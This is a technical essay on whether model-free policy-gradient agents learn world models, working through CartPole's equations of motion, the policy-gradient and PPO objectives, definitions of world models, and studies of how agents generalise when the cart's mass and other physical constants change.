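# Do model-free policy-gradient agents learn world models, or only a mapping from observation to action?

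## Policy gradients, CartPole and what would count as a world model

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by acting. The agent receives an observation of its environment, picks an action, and gets back a new observation and a number called the reward. Its policy is the trained rule that turns observations into actions. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase total reward. Policy-gradient methods do this directly. They run the policy, record how much reward followed each action, and make the better-rewarded actions more likely. None of these steps requires predicting what the environment will do next.

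Such a policy can still balance a pole or find its way through a maze, but only because its actions fit how the environment works. One explanation is that training produces a model of the environment in the network, and good actions follow from that model. Another is that training produces many heuristics of the form "when it looks like this, do that", and the network reflects how the environment works only in that these heuristics succeed.

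### CartPole

The standard small test case is CartPole. A pole hinged to a cart starts nearly upright, and the agent has to keep it there by pushing the cart along a frictionless track. The problem goes back to a paper by Barto, Sutton and Anderson, and most people now meet it in Gymnasium, an open-source library. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) presents the library as a standard interface between environments and training algorithms.

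At every step the agent receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle from the vertical and angular velocity. It must then push the cart left or right with a fixed force. According to the library's page for the task, the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step, including the one on which the pole falls. Each episode starts with all four numbers at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. It ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 m from the centre, or after 500 steps. The registered threshold for success is a total reward of 475.

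That page doesn't give the physical constants. In *CARL* (2021), a benchmark in which researchers can vary them, the defaults are a push of 10 N, gravity of 9.8 m/s², a cart mass of 1.0 kg, a pole mass of 0.1 kg, a pole length of 0.5 m and an update every 0.02 s. A perfect episode therefore lasts ten simulated seconds. *Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control with Active Uncertainty Reduction* (2019) gives the pole's length as 1 m. The two figures are consistent because the simulator stores half the pole's length, according to a comment in the code.

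The equations of motion are short enough to print. They stand in a copy of the Gymnasium code that the programmer jeremybk21 (2023) posted with a different action space. Write $x$ for the cart's position, $\psi$ for the pole's angle (positive to the right), $F$ for the push (+10 or −10), $m_c$ and $m_p$ for the masses of cart and pole, $\ell$ for the half-length and $g$ for gravity. Then

$$u = \frac{F + m_p \ell\, \dot\psi^2 \sin\psi}{m_c + m_p}, \qquad \ddot\psi = \frac{g \sin\psi - u\cos\psi}{\ell\left(\frac{4}{3} - \frac{m_p \cos^2\psi}{m_c + m_p}\right)}, \qquad \ddot x = u - \frac{m_p \ell\, \ddot\psi \cos\psi}{m_c + m_p}.$$

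The simulator adds 0.02 times the old velocities to the positions, then adds 0.02 times the accelerations to the velocities. This rule for computing the next state from the current state and the action is the environment's dynamics, and constants such as $m_c$ and $\ell$ are its physical parameters.

In the simplest case, the cart and pole are at rest, the pole is exactly upright, and the agent pushes the cart to the right. The cart accelerates at about 9.76 m/s² and the pole at about −14.6 rad/s², to the left. After one step the state has gone from (0, 0, 0, 0) to roughly (0, 0.195, 0, −0.293). A predictor of CartPole is anything that produces those four numbers from that state and push, and does the same for other states and for pushes to the left. A controller only has to choose "left" or "right", so success at the task is little evidence that an agent can accurately predict the next state.

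With the constants fixed, the four observed numbers are the whole state, so information from earlier steps wouldn't help predict the next state. A memoryless policy, whose action depends only on the current observation, therefore loses nothing in standard CartPole. A recurrent policy carries information from earlier steps in an internal state, which becomes useful when the observation leaves out part of the environment's state.

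### What the policy gradient rewards

Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's weights and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. A trajectory $\tau$ is one run of states and actions. OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation*, a teaching text, derives the gradient from the probability of a trajectory, and the derivation is worth following because it contains the exact line at which the physics drops out:

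$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \rho_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the dynamics. Training tries to raise $J(\theta)$, the average over trajectories of the total reward $R(\tau)$. Because the derivative of $\log x$ is $1/x$, the gradient of $P(\tau \mid \theta)$ equals $P(\tau \mid \theta)$ times the gradient of its logarithm, and so the gradient of $J$ is the average of $R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log P(\tau \mid \theta)$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum with three kinds of term, for the starting state, the dynamics and the policy. Only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$. The gradients of all the others are zero, which leaves

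$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)\right].$$

Two changes make this less noisy without altering its average. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so each action's weight need only count the reward that came after. And one may subtract from that weight the reward that the policy earns on average from the same state. The result is the usual form, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists among the most common estimators. With the observation $o_t$ in place of the state, since the observation is all that a memoryless policy receives, it reads

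$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\, A_t\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over runs of the current policy. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more likely. The advantage, $A_t$, is how much better that action did than the policy's average from that point, and it is negative if the action did worse.

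For example, a CartPole policy can have just four weights and push right with probability $\sigma(\theta \cdot o)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The gradient of the log-probability of "right" is then $(1 - \pi_\theta(\text{right} \mid o))\, o$. Suppose the cart is still at the centre and the pole leans right by 0.05 rad and is turning right at 0.3 rad/s. The policy gives "right" a probability of 0.6 and pushes right, and the advantage is +2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update adds 0.1 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.08 times the observation to the weights, which is (0, 0, 0.004, 0.024). This computation includes no predicted next observation, so training has no prediction error to reduce. The cart's mass can affect the weights only by changing the samples used in this formula.

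The policy-gradient objective doesn't reward prediction, but training on it may still produce a network that predicts. If information about the dynamics helps a policy pick better actions, a policy whose weights carry this information earns more reward, and the gradient points towards those weights. How often that happens, and in which tasks, is an empirical question.

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, runs a batch of episodes, weights each action by the reward its episode earned, takes one gradient step, then discards the batch and starts again. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech derive the formula. Code for REINFORCE usually computes a "loss", as code for a predictive network does, but the resemblance is superficial. OpenAI warns students that this number does not measure performance and that a falling loss does not indicate progress.

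Most implementations add a critic, a second network that estimates future reward. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of the same course, describes the usual method, which trains the critic alongside the policy to minimise the squared error of its estimates and uses those estimates to compute the advantage. In CartPole, where every step earns a reward of 1, the critic learns to predict roughly how many steps are left before the episode ends. But this prediction is a single number, and it depends on the current policy as much as on the physics. The critic can give a badly tilted pole a low value without predicting where the pole will be 0.02 s later. Engineers often discard the critic after training, since the policy can act without it.

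Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, takes several update steps on each batch of experience, and for that it needs a brake. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the paper that introduced it, warns that its starting objective would lead to excessively large changes of the policy if nothing constrained it. PPO therefore tracks the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises

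$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)\right], \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\theta_\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)}.$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a good action had a probability of 0.50, the objective stops improving once the probability reaches 0.60. Strictly, PPO therefore optimizes a substitute for expected reward, and OpenAI says the common label "policy gradient algorithm" is slightly inaccurate. This difference hardly matters for the question of world models, because the objective is still computed from action probabilities and advantages.

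All of these methods are model-free. OpenAI's *Part 2*, the course's chapter on kinds of algorithm, defines a model of the environment as "a function which predicts state transitions and rewards" and sorts algorithms by whether they use one. AlphaZero, for example, is model-based because it plans its moves in board games by looking ahead. The label describes the training procedure and doesn't depend on what a trained network turns out to contain. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make the same distinction in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. The designers of a model-based system decide where the model sits and how it learns, so researchers don't have to search for it. A model-free algorithm has no explicit model, but other researchers have reported map-like representations in navigation agents trained with such an algorithm.

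Developers also use PPO and its variants to train language models, the setting of *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026). Finding a world model in one of these would not show that policy-gradient training produced it, because the network had already been trained to predict text and may have learned the world model then.

### Four claims in one phrase

Much of the disagreement about whether an agent "has a world model" arises because the phrase can mean at least four different things.

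- The network represents the present state. Its activations (the numbers that its units compute on the way from observation to action) carry the pole's angle, say, or the agent's place in a maze.
- The network represents a physical parameter, so that some of its activations vary with the mass of the cart when the mass varies.
- The network contains the transition rule: given a state and an action, one can work out the next state from what is inside it.
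- The network uses one of these things to choose its actions.

In CartPole, these claims differ greatly. The network trivially represents the state, because it receives the state as input. We can hardly test whether it represents the cart's mass if every episode uses a 1.0 kg cart, because there is no variation in mass for the activations to track. Even if the mass varied, a memoryless policy could not track it, because a single snapshot of positions and velocities does not reveal it. Finding the transition rule in the network would show much more, because the rule would have to produce the 0.195 and −0.293 in the example above, as well as the corresponding figures for other states and the other push.

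None of these claims implies the others. A network could encode the transition rule for the 1.0 kg cart with the mass absorbed into its weights, so that no activation represents the mass. Another network could encode an estimate of the mass but use it only to decide how readily to change the direction of the push, and have no information that could be used to predict the next state. Information can also be present in a network without affecting its output, so finding it there doesn't show that the network uses it.

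In the strict sense, a world model represents the environment's transition rule, and this is the sense needed to distinguish modelling an environment from only mapping observations to actions. Many published findings of "world models" concern only the present state. They can be good findings, but a map that marks the agent's location does not show what happens when the agent turns left. To understand an environment, and not only solve it, an agent must hold information about the dynamics and be able to use it to make correct predictions, or pursue new goals, beyond the task it trained on.

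### Probes and interventions

Researchers look for such information with probes and interventions. A probe is a small predictor, often just a weighted sum, trained to estimate a chosen quantity from a network's activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations or inputs to test whether the output changes as predicted.

Li and colleagues give the example of a network that an earlier team had trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. That team found a single neuron whose activation distinguished positive reviews from negative ones about as well as the best purpose-built classifiers of the time. Reading one neuron's activation is about the simplest possible probe. The team then intervened by fixing the neuron's value while the network generated text. The network wrote negative continuations when the value was zero and positive ones when it was one. The probe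 had shown that the network contained information about sentiment, and the intervention showed that its output depended on that information.

The same two steps can be applied to a controller. One would first train a probe to read the pole's angle from a hidden layer. Then, while the pole leans right, one would overwrite the activations so that the probe's output indicates a left lean, and check whether the push changes sides. The second step matters because a capable enough probe can find patterns that the network never uses, which is the main known weakness of probes.

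### Two definitions

Li and colleagues turn this practice into a definition. Split a network into an early part $f_1$, which turns the input into activations, and a late part $f_2$, which turns the activations into the output. Let $\alpha$ be the process by which the world produces the input, such as a camera. The activations contain a world model $M$ if there are two functions, $\varphi_1$ from the world to $M$ and $g$ from the activations to $M$, such that

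$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha.$$

There are two ways to get from the world to the model, and they give the same answer. One is to simplify the world directly, as when someone marks a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. The other is to let the robot's network process its camera image and then read the position from the network's activations. Both $\varphi_1$ and $g$ must come from a class of simple functions chosen beforehand (for $g$, typically the linear ones). Without that restriction, any network would count as containing a model of anything, since a complicated enough $g$ could compute the model on its own.

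Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases that the definition still allows. A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the same thing directly from the input. The pole's angle in CartPole fails this condition because it is the third input number, so finding it in a hidden layer shows nothing about the network. If an agent receives a record of the cart's positions but not its velocity, its activations may still encode the velocity. This would not count as learned either, because in this simulator the velocity is the difference between two successive positions divided by 0.02, which is a linear function of the input. More generally, a theorem by Floris Takens shows that for a system with $n$ dimensions, a window of $2n+1$ successive readings of a single quantity is in most cases enough to reconstruct the full state. When input and activations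 differ so much in size that comparing them is unfair, Li and colleagues suggest replacing the trained layers with a random function and checking whether the probe does just as well.

A second condition is that the model be "emergent", meaning that no simple function could read it from the output. A hidden unit that stands for "push right now" fails this test in a CartPole policy because the output already contains that information. The last condition is causal. In its complete form, the model must determine the whole output. In its weaker form, the model must determine some aspect of the output, as the sentiment neuron determines the tone of the text but not the next letter. The causal condition alone would not exclude the trivial case in CartPole, where the push is a function of the four state numbers whatever the network has learned. The requirement that the model be "learned" excludes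 that case.

This definition concerns what happens inside the network, not how well the network performs. A program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, but Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. They also expect mixed cases, because real networks satisfy the equations only approximately. Work on a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello found both a representation of the board and a set of brittle heuristics. For policy-gradient agents too, the question may be how much of each a network contains.

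The definition leaves out the effect of actions, an omission acknowledged in the paper that proposes it. It covers representations of the present state, and it can cover a physical parameter if the parameter varies between episodes, but it doesn't cover the transition rule. Richens et al. (2025), whose theorem concerns agents that can pursue many goals, instead define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition function with bounded error. This is an estimate $\hat P(s' \mid s, a)$ that stays within a stated distance of the true probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$.

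This definition is narrower than that of Li and colleagues in one way, because a representation of the maze or the board no longer qualifies unless it includes the consequences of actions. It is broader in another, because it doesn't restrict the form the information takes, so the tic-tac-toe lookup table would seem to pass with an error of zero. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so even a blind guess is within 1 of the truth, and a claim to have found a world model of this kind means little without a stated bound on the error.

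## One CartPole policy that works for many masses

Suppose the cart has a mass of 1 kg in one episode and 3 kg in the next, and the agent isn't told about the change. One policy can keep the pole up both times without carrying any information about the mass, and CartPole's equations of motion are simple enough to show why. If the policy sets its push by multiplying the pole's angle and angular velocity by two fixed numbers, it can steady the pole on carts whose masses differ by a factor of more than thirty.

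### The pole near upright

While the pole is nearly vertical, $\sin\psi$ is close to $\psi$, $\cos\psi$ is close to 1, and the term containing $\dot\psi^2$ is negligible. With $M = m_c + m_p$ for the total mass, the equation for the pole reduces to

$$\ddot\psi = \frac{g\psi - F/M}{D}, \qquad D = \ell\left(\frac{4}{3} - \frac{m_p}{M}\right).$$

Gravity accelerates a leaning pole in the direction it leans. Pushing the cart in the same direction counteracts this by moving the cart back under the pole, and the effect of a given push depends on the total mass. $D$ is always positive and barely changes with the cart's mass, from 0.62 m for a 1 kg cart to 0.65 m for a 3 kg one.

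Now let the push depend on the angle and the angular velocity, $F = k_1\psi + k_2\dot\psi$. Putting this into the equation gives

$$\ddot\psi + \frac{k_2}{MD}\,\dot\psi + \frac{k_1/M - g}{D}\,\psi = 0.$$

The solutions are built from exponentials $e^{st}$, where $s$ is a root of the quadratic with these coefficients. The pole returns to upright if both roots have a negative real part, which for such a quadratic happens exactly when both coefficients are positive. So the pole is stable when

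$$k_2 > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad k_1 > Mg.$$

The mass enters only through an inequality. A controller designer doesn't need its value, only an assurance that it is below $k_1/g$.

Take $k_1 = 40$ newtons per radian and $k_2 = 10$ newtons per radian per second, with the usual 0.1 kg pole. The same two gains give these results:

| Cart mass | Total mass | Roots (per second) | Pole |
|---|---|---|---|
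| 0.1 kg | 0.2 kg | −3.9 and −116 | falls, because of the 0.02 s step |
| 0.5 kg | 0.6 kg | −4.0 and −24.6 | stays up |
| 1 kg | 1.1 kg | −4.0 and −10.6 | stays up |
| 3 kg | 3.1 kg | −1.3 and −3.7 | stays up |
| 5 kg | 5.1 kg | +0.8 and −3.8 | falls |

On the 5 kg cart, a pole that starts at rest, leaning 0.05 rad, reaches the 12-degree limit after about two seconds. The upper limit on the total mass is 40/9.8, or about 4.1 kg.

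The lower limit comes from the simulator's time step. The gains would balance a very light cart in continuous time, but the simulator computes a new state only every 0.02 s, and each step multiplies an exponential component with root $s$ by $1 + 0.02s$. For a root of −116, that factor is −1.32, so the lean changes sign at every step and grows by about a third. Both roots have to stay above −100, which requires a total mass of at least 0.22 kg. The gains therefore work for carts from about 0.12 kg to about 4 kg.

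### What the simplified pole leaves out

This calculation ignores the cart's position, but an episode also ends when the cart gets 2.4 m from the centre, so a stable pole doesn't guarantee a successful episode. If the cart starts at rest in the centre with the pole leaning 0.05 rad, a 1 kg cart steadies the pole and then coasts at about 0.17 m/s, which leaves it 1.7 m from the centre after ten seconds. A 3 kg cart responds more slowly, coasts at 0.51 m/s, and reaches the limit after about five and a half seconds with the pole still up.

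Using the other two observed numbers, cart position and velocity, fixes this. The policy adds 1 newton for every metre of displacement and 2 newtons for every metre per second of cart velocity, both pushing away from the centre. This works because the outward push tips the pole towards the centre, and the cart then follows the pole back. The four-weight rule is stable for total masses up to about 3.1 kg. That limit is lower than without position control, and the 3 kg cart is only just within it, but one set of weights still covers masses that differ by more than a factor of ten.

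The second omission is that CartPole accepts only a full push of 10 N to the left or right, so a policy can't apply the 2 N that the rule above gives for a lean of 0.05 rad. The obvious way to adapt the rule is to push right whenever $40\psi + 10\dot\psi$ is positive and left otherwise. Only the sign of the sum matters, so weights of 4 and 1 give the same policy. The number 40 therefore has no meaning of its own, and the condition $k_1 > Mg$ no longer applies.

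The strength of the push limits the on/off rule. A push of 10 N can reverse the fall of a pole at rest only if $g\psi$ is less than $10/M$. For a 1 kg cart this allows a lean of 0.93 rad, far beyond the point where the episode ends. For a 5 kg cart it allows 0.20 rad, and since no episode starts with a lean above 0.05 rad, the on/off rule can hold up a pole that the proportional rule drops. The pole wobbles around the vertical instead of settling, because the smallest available correction is a full push for 0.02 s. The on/off rule used in the game therefore also tolerates different masses, though its exact range differs from the proportional rule's and it copes better with heavy carts.

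### Gains from a false model

*Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019) shows that one can derive working gains for the pole from a wrong model. This answers the possible objection that the designer put the physics into the policy by using the equations of motion to choose 40 and 10.

Their version assumes a cart much heavier than the pole, and they measure the push in the opposite direction, so stabilising gains are negative. With $L$ for the pole's length, $M$ (in their notation) for the mass of the cart alone, and gains $u_1$ on the angle and $u_2$ on the angular velocity, the true pole under feedback obeys

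$$\ddot\psi = \frac{(Mg + u_1)\,\psi + u_2\,\dot\psi}{ML}.$$

Now replace the physics with an imaginary system built from four random numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, in which $p$ plays the part of the angle and $q$ that of the angular velocity:

$$\dot p = a\,p + b\,q, \qquad \dot q = (c + u_1)\,p + (d + u_2)\,q.$$

Find gains that stabilise this imaginary system, and then use them on the real pole.

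For example, suppose the random numbers are $a = 0.5$, $b = 1.2$, $c = -0.7$ and $d = 0.4$. No real pole fits these numbers, because the "angle" grows by itself and the "velocity" isn't the rate at which the angle changes. Gains of $u_1 = -16.2$ and $u_2 = -8.9$ put both roots of this imaginary system at −4. On a real pole with $M$ = 1 kg, $L$ = 1 m and $g$ = 9.8 m/s², the same gains produce roots of about −0.8 and −8.1, so the pole stays up. If $b$ had been −1.2, the same method would have given a positive $u_1$, and the push would have helped the pole fall.

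Freeman and colleagues claim only that a single random draw has a probability above zero of solving the problem. This is compatible with their statement that random search solves it "with high probability", because someone who can keep drawing and testing will eventually succeed. In the example, about four in ten draws work for this pole when the four numbers are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The success rate could hardly exceed half, because half of the draws have a negative $b$ and nearly all of those fail.

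They also write that almost any pair of negative gains stabilises the pole, but their own equation for the true pole is stricter. It requires $u_2 < 0$ and $u_1 < -Mg$, the same condition as before with the signs reversed. On a 1 kg cart, the pole falls with gains of −5 and −5 because $u_1$ must be below about −9.8.

Neither point weakens the argument much. The imaginary model makes no useful predictions and contains no estimate of the pole's length or the cart's mass, yet it can still lead to a policy that works. A working policy therefore doesn't imply an accurate model, even when the policy came from a model. The argument doesn't show what a network learns in training, because it involves no training. Freeman and colleagues warn that few problems leave so much freedom, and they used a harder version for their training experiments, in which the pole starts out hanging down.

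### Why reward need not lead to an estimate of the mass

Getting from "one rule suffices" to a claim about trained agents requires an argument with four premises. The argument concerns a memoryless policy and a cart whose mass changes from episode to episode.

1. The policy receives only the four current numbers.
2. The same four numbers can occur at different masses, so they do not determine the mass in this episode.
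3. Some memoryless policy keeps the pole up for all 500 steps at every mass in the range.
4. Once a policy survives every episode, all returns equal 500, and the reward no longer favours one surviving policy over another.

Training can therefore end with a policy that does not identify the mass in any episode, and the reward does not favor changing it. A particular network could still contain information about mass, but its success at the task is not evidence that it does.

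Two successive observations and the push between them are enough to determine the cart's mass. For example, the same push to the right from rest gives the pole an angular velocity of −0.293 rad/s on a 1 kg cart but only −0.099 rad/s on a 3 kg cart. A memoryless policy sees only the current observation, so it can't determine the mass this way.

That one policy works for all masses is the premise that could most easily fail in another task. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) state in *Contextualize Me* when it holds. They call the changeable constants of an environment its context. For any two contexts, either one policy is optimal in both or there is at least one "conflict state", which an agent can reach in both but where the best action differs. In their three-state example, the same action from the same state leads to a reward of 10 in one context and 1 in the other, so no policy that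 sees only the state can do well in both. They conclude that an optimal policy for all contexts is guaranteed to exist only if the policy also receives the context.

CartPole mostly avoids this because so many actions are optimal. An action is optimal if the agent can still reach step 500 after it. From most states near the vertical, both pushes are optimal, because a push in the wrong direction on a 1 kg cart changes the pole's angular velocity by about 0.29 rad/s, and the next push can undo it. Conflicts can arise only in states near the limit of what the cart can recover from, and a competent policy rarely reaches those states.

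Good policies are so common that some networks have one before any training. In *The Difficulty of Cartpole*, the programmer nickjalbert created 2,000 small networks with four hidden units each and let them play untrained. Fifty of them, or 2.5%, reached his 200-step cap. Games played with random pushes usually lasted 10 to 30 steps, and the longest of 2,000 lasted 104. Each network apparently played only once, so some of the fifty may have had a lucky start. But because none had been trained, their success can't have come from anything they had learned about the cart. Freeman and colleagues similarly observe that a wide range of weights for a simple linear policy solves the balancing task.

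If the policy always survives, a push in either direction at step 100 is followed by 400 more units of reward, so the advantage of either push is zero, and so is the average gradient. In practice the weights still change, for reasons unrelated to the mass. A critic that receives only the four numbers has no input that distinguishes step 100 from step 400, so its estimates are wrong and the computed advantages are noisy. Many implementations also add a bonus for keeping the policy's choices random.

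A policy that samples its pushes at random also retains a small chance of failure, and as long as it sometimes fails, the reward favours a larger safety margin. When the masses vary, the reward favours a better compromise between them, with weights that rarely fail at any of them. A memoryless policy that already covers the range has little to gain from guessing the mass.

The result would be different if the reward still distinguished between policies that balance the pole. If an agent could choose how hard to push and lost reward for effort, the way to balance a 3 kg cart with the least effort would differ from the way to balance a 1 kg cart, and estimating the mass would help the agent get more reward. Pendulum, another standard task, has a reward of this kind, which decreases as the pendulum's angle from upright, its speed and the agent's effort increase. Benjamins and colleagues trained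 an agent on the default Pendulum with soft actor-critic, another model-free method, and then changed one constant at a time to between 0.1 and 2.2 times its normal value. The agent performed much worse when they changed gravity, the pendulum's length or the simulator's time step.

### CartPole agents on changed masses, lengths and forces

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) made the earliest systematic measurements with policy-gradient methods. They trained agents with PPO and with A2C, an older policy-gradient method that also uses a critic, on three versions of CartPole. The default version kept all constants fixed. The random version drew a push of 5 to 15 N, a length of 0.25 to 0.75 and a pole mass of 0.05 to 0.5 kg for each episode. The extreme version drew its constants from outside these ranges. The agents trained for 15,000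 episodes and were tested on 1,000. The task was the older 200-step version, and an episode counted as a success if the agent kept the pole up for 195 steps.

Memoryless A2C and PPO agents succeeded in 100% of episodes when trained and tested on the default version, and also when trained and tested on the random version. Packer and colleagues summarize performance beyond the training range as the geometric mean of the success rates in three cases: default to random, default to extreme, and random to extreme. This mean was 94% for A2C and 86% for PPO, with wide variation between runs. That is a strong result, given that they had picked the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the default version would struggle on the random one and fail on the extreme one. The PPO average could still include one weak case, since success rates of 100%, 100% and 64% also have a geometric mean of 86%.

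The experiments did not vary the mass of the cart, but varying the push has a similar effect because the cart's response depends mainly on the push divided by the total mass. A push of 5 N on the standard cart and pole acts much like a push of 10 N on twice the total mass. The range of 5 to 15 N therefore corresponds to cart masses of roughly 0.6 to 2.1 kg, well inside the range of the worked example.

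Packer and colleagues also tried recurrent policies, which could use past steps to estimate the constants. One method feeds past actions and rewards back into the network so that it can adapt to the current environment. On CartPole, none of the recurrent policies beat the plain memoryless agents, and most did much worse, some even on the default version. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training recurrent networks. The agents with the best scores had no way to estimate the constants from past steps, but the comparison doesn't show how useful such an estimate would be to a well-trained agent.

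In a later experiment, Benjamins and colleagues drew 64 pole lengths between 0.25 and 0.75. They trained one general agent on all of them without telling it the length, and a separate specialist for each length. The general agent completed around 40% fewer episodes than the specialists, and its typical score was at least 30 points lower. They attributed this gap to the general agent not knowing the pole length.

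That reading is doubtful for CartPole. Packer and colleagues used the same lengths in their random version, where memoryless PPO and A2C agents succeeded every time, even though forces and pole masses also changed. Benjamins and colleagues instead used C51, which learns to estimate the reward that will follow each action and is not a policy-gradient method. The earlier agents also had to last for only 200 steps. The gap may therefore come more from the difficulty of training one network on many tasks than from any conflict between short and long poles. Each specialist also gets to do all its training on a single length.

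Other reports agree that agents cope within their training range and get worse outside it. *CARL* draws this conclusion for its whole collection of environments. For CartPole, *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that when an agent trained on one cart mass has to balance another, its performance falls as the difference in mass grows. Pole length and pole mass show similar patterns. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) instead cites earlier work in which standard agents generalised well on CartPole without receiving the constants. It therefore used the task to measure how much irrelevant extra inputs harm an agent. These reports conflict less than they seem to, because a policy can work across a wide range of conditions and still get worse outside it. Whether it looks robust depends on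 how far beyond that range it is tested.

How far a policy generalises also depends on how the network trained. In *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained PPO agents on pushes of 7 to 13 N and pole lengths of 0.45 to 0.55, then tested them on pushes of 1 to 40 N and lengths of 0.1 to 1.7. The ordinary agent learned the training range but failed on unfamiliar lengths. A second agent had an information bottleneck. The first part of its network passed on a deliberately noisy summary of the observation, and training penalised the summary for carrying much information. This agent handled almost all of the test settings. Beyond the test range, it still scored within 5 points of the maximum of 200 at lengths of up to 6.8 and pushes of 80 and 160 N.

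Lu and colleagues' CartPole results don't require their explanation that the bottleneck forces the network to learn a general representation of the environment's dynamics. The stability condition $k_1 > Mg$ doesn't include pole length, and with the standard masses, the gains of 40 and 10 are stable in the simplified equations at every length from 0.1 to 6.8. A network that only computes a weighted sum of its inputs could therefore pass the length test without representing the dynamics. It seems at least as likely that the penalty removed some over-precise responses to the training data and left a simpler rule that happens to work nearly everywhere. Probing the network for the length or the push force could have helped to decide between the two explanations, but they report only scores for CartPole. It is also unclear whether the agent received the physical parameters directly, which would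 make this a different test. Their general description says that it does, but their list of environments gives CartPole just four inputs.

### Traces, correlations and limits

The strongest objection to the argument is that an agent trained on 1 kg carts may have weights that suit 1 kg carts. In that sense, the weights contain information about the mass even if no activation varies with it.

Such traces exist, at least in harder tasks. In *How You Act Tells a Lot* (2019), Pan, Wang and colleagues treated them as a privacy problem and tested whether someone who can only run a policy could find out which environment it was trained in. They gave each of their simulated walking robots several configurations, such as a heavy torso or slippery joints, and trained PPO policies on each configuration. They then ran every policy in all the configurations, recorded the mean and variance of its scores,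 and trained a simple classifier to identify the training configuration from these numbers. On new policies, the classifier identified the right configuration 81% of the time for a one-legged hopping robot and 82% for a two-legged runner, with six candidates each (17% by chance), and 89% for a two-legged walker with nine candidates (11% by chance).

So a policy-gradient agent's behaviour can reveal the physics of its training environment. But the attacker supplies most of the knowledge, including a working simulator for every candidate and a set of other policies for comparison. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the policy itself could use the information, for instance to predict the next state. Pan and colleagues also call recovering the exact dynamics from a policy an ill-posed problem, because different dynamics can explain the same behaviour, and they expect policies that generalise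 widely to be harder to identify. Their classifier could not identify the training mass of a CartPole policy that scores 500 at every candidate mass, because its scores would all be the same. The policy's action probabilities might still contain information about the mass. In a separate experiment with simple mazes, Pan and colleagues compared action probabilities instead of scores and recovered 96% of the floor plan from policy-gradient agents.

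A trace of this kind also reflects only what was typical in training. Because it is the same in every episode, the policy can't use it to work out that the current cart weighs 3 kg.

Another objection to the premise about observations is that the four numbers may be evidence about the mass even though they don't determine it. Heavy carts respond less to each push, so large velocities are more common with light ones. After a first push to the right from near rest, the pole's angular velocity lies between roughly −0.34 and −0.24 rad/s on a 1 kg cart, and between −0.15 and −0.05 rad/s on a 3 kg cart. These ranges don't overlap, so an observer who knew that exactly one push had occurred could tell the two carts apart from a single observation.

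A memoryless policy does not know how many pushes have occurred, and a few pushes in a row bring the heavy cart to the same velocity. The relation between the velocities doesn't help either. Eliminating the push from the two simplified equations of motion leaves

$$\ddot x + \frac{4\ell}{3}\,\ddot\psi = g\psi,$$

from which the masses have vanished. After a push from rest, the cart's velocity is two thirds of the pole's angular velocity in size, whether the cart weighs 1 kg or 3 kg. The ratio could say something about the pole's length. For the mass, only the size of the movements is a clue, and a weak one.

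The premise should therefore be that one observation carries some information about the mass but doesn't identify it. If the masses varied in training, a probe on the trained policy's hidden activations would probably predict the mass somewhat better than chance, just because the inputs correlate with it. By the standard Li and colleagues set, this would be evidence of a learned model only if an equally simple probe did worse on the four input numbers.

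Finally, every policy fails somewhere, and where it fails reveals something about the assumptions built into it. The proportional rule's limit follows directly from its weights. With $k_1 = 40$, it works only up to a total mass of 4.1 kg. Someone who measured only where this rule succeeds and fails could work out $k_1$, so in that sense a policy does contain an assumption about the physics.

This assumption contains little information about the mass, though, because it is only an upper bound, which carts of 0.5, 1 and 3 kg would all satisfy. In the real game, the push is always 10 N, so the overall size of the weights doesn't affect which way the rule pushes, and no policy has enough force to balance a very heavy cart. Even for the proportional rule, the condition limits only the product of mass and gravity, so gains of 40 and 10 are enough for 4.1 kg under the Earth's gravity and about 25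 kg under the Moon's.

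## Cart-pole with missing observations and navigation without sight

A CartPole policy receives a fresh observation every 0.02 s, so it can correct a mistake before it grows. Prediction becomes useful when observations go missing. Suppose the policy sees the cart and pole at rest with the pole upright, then gets no further observations. A memoryless policy that responds by pushing right will keep pushing right, and by the ninth step, after 0.18 s, the pole will be past the 12-degree limit.

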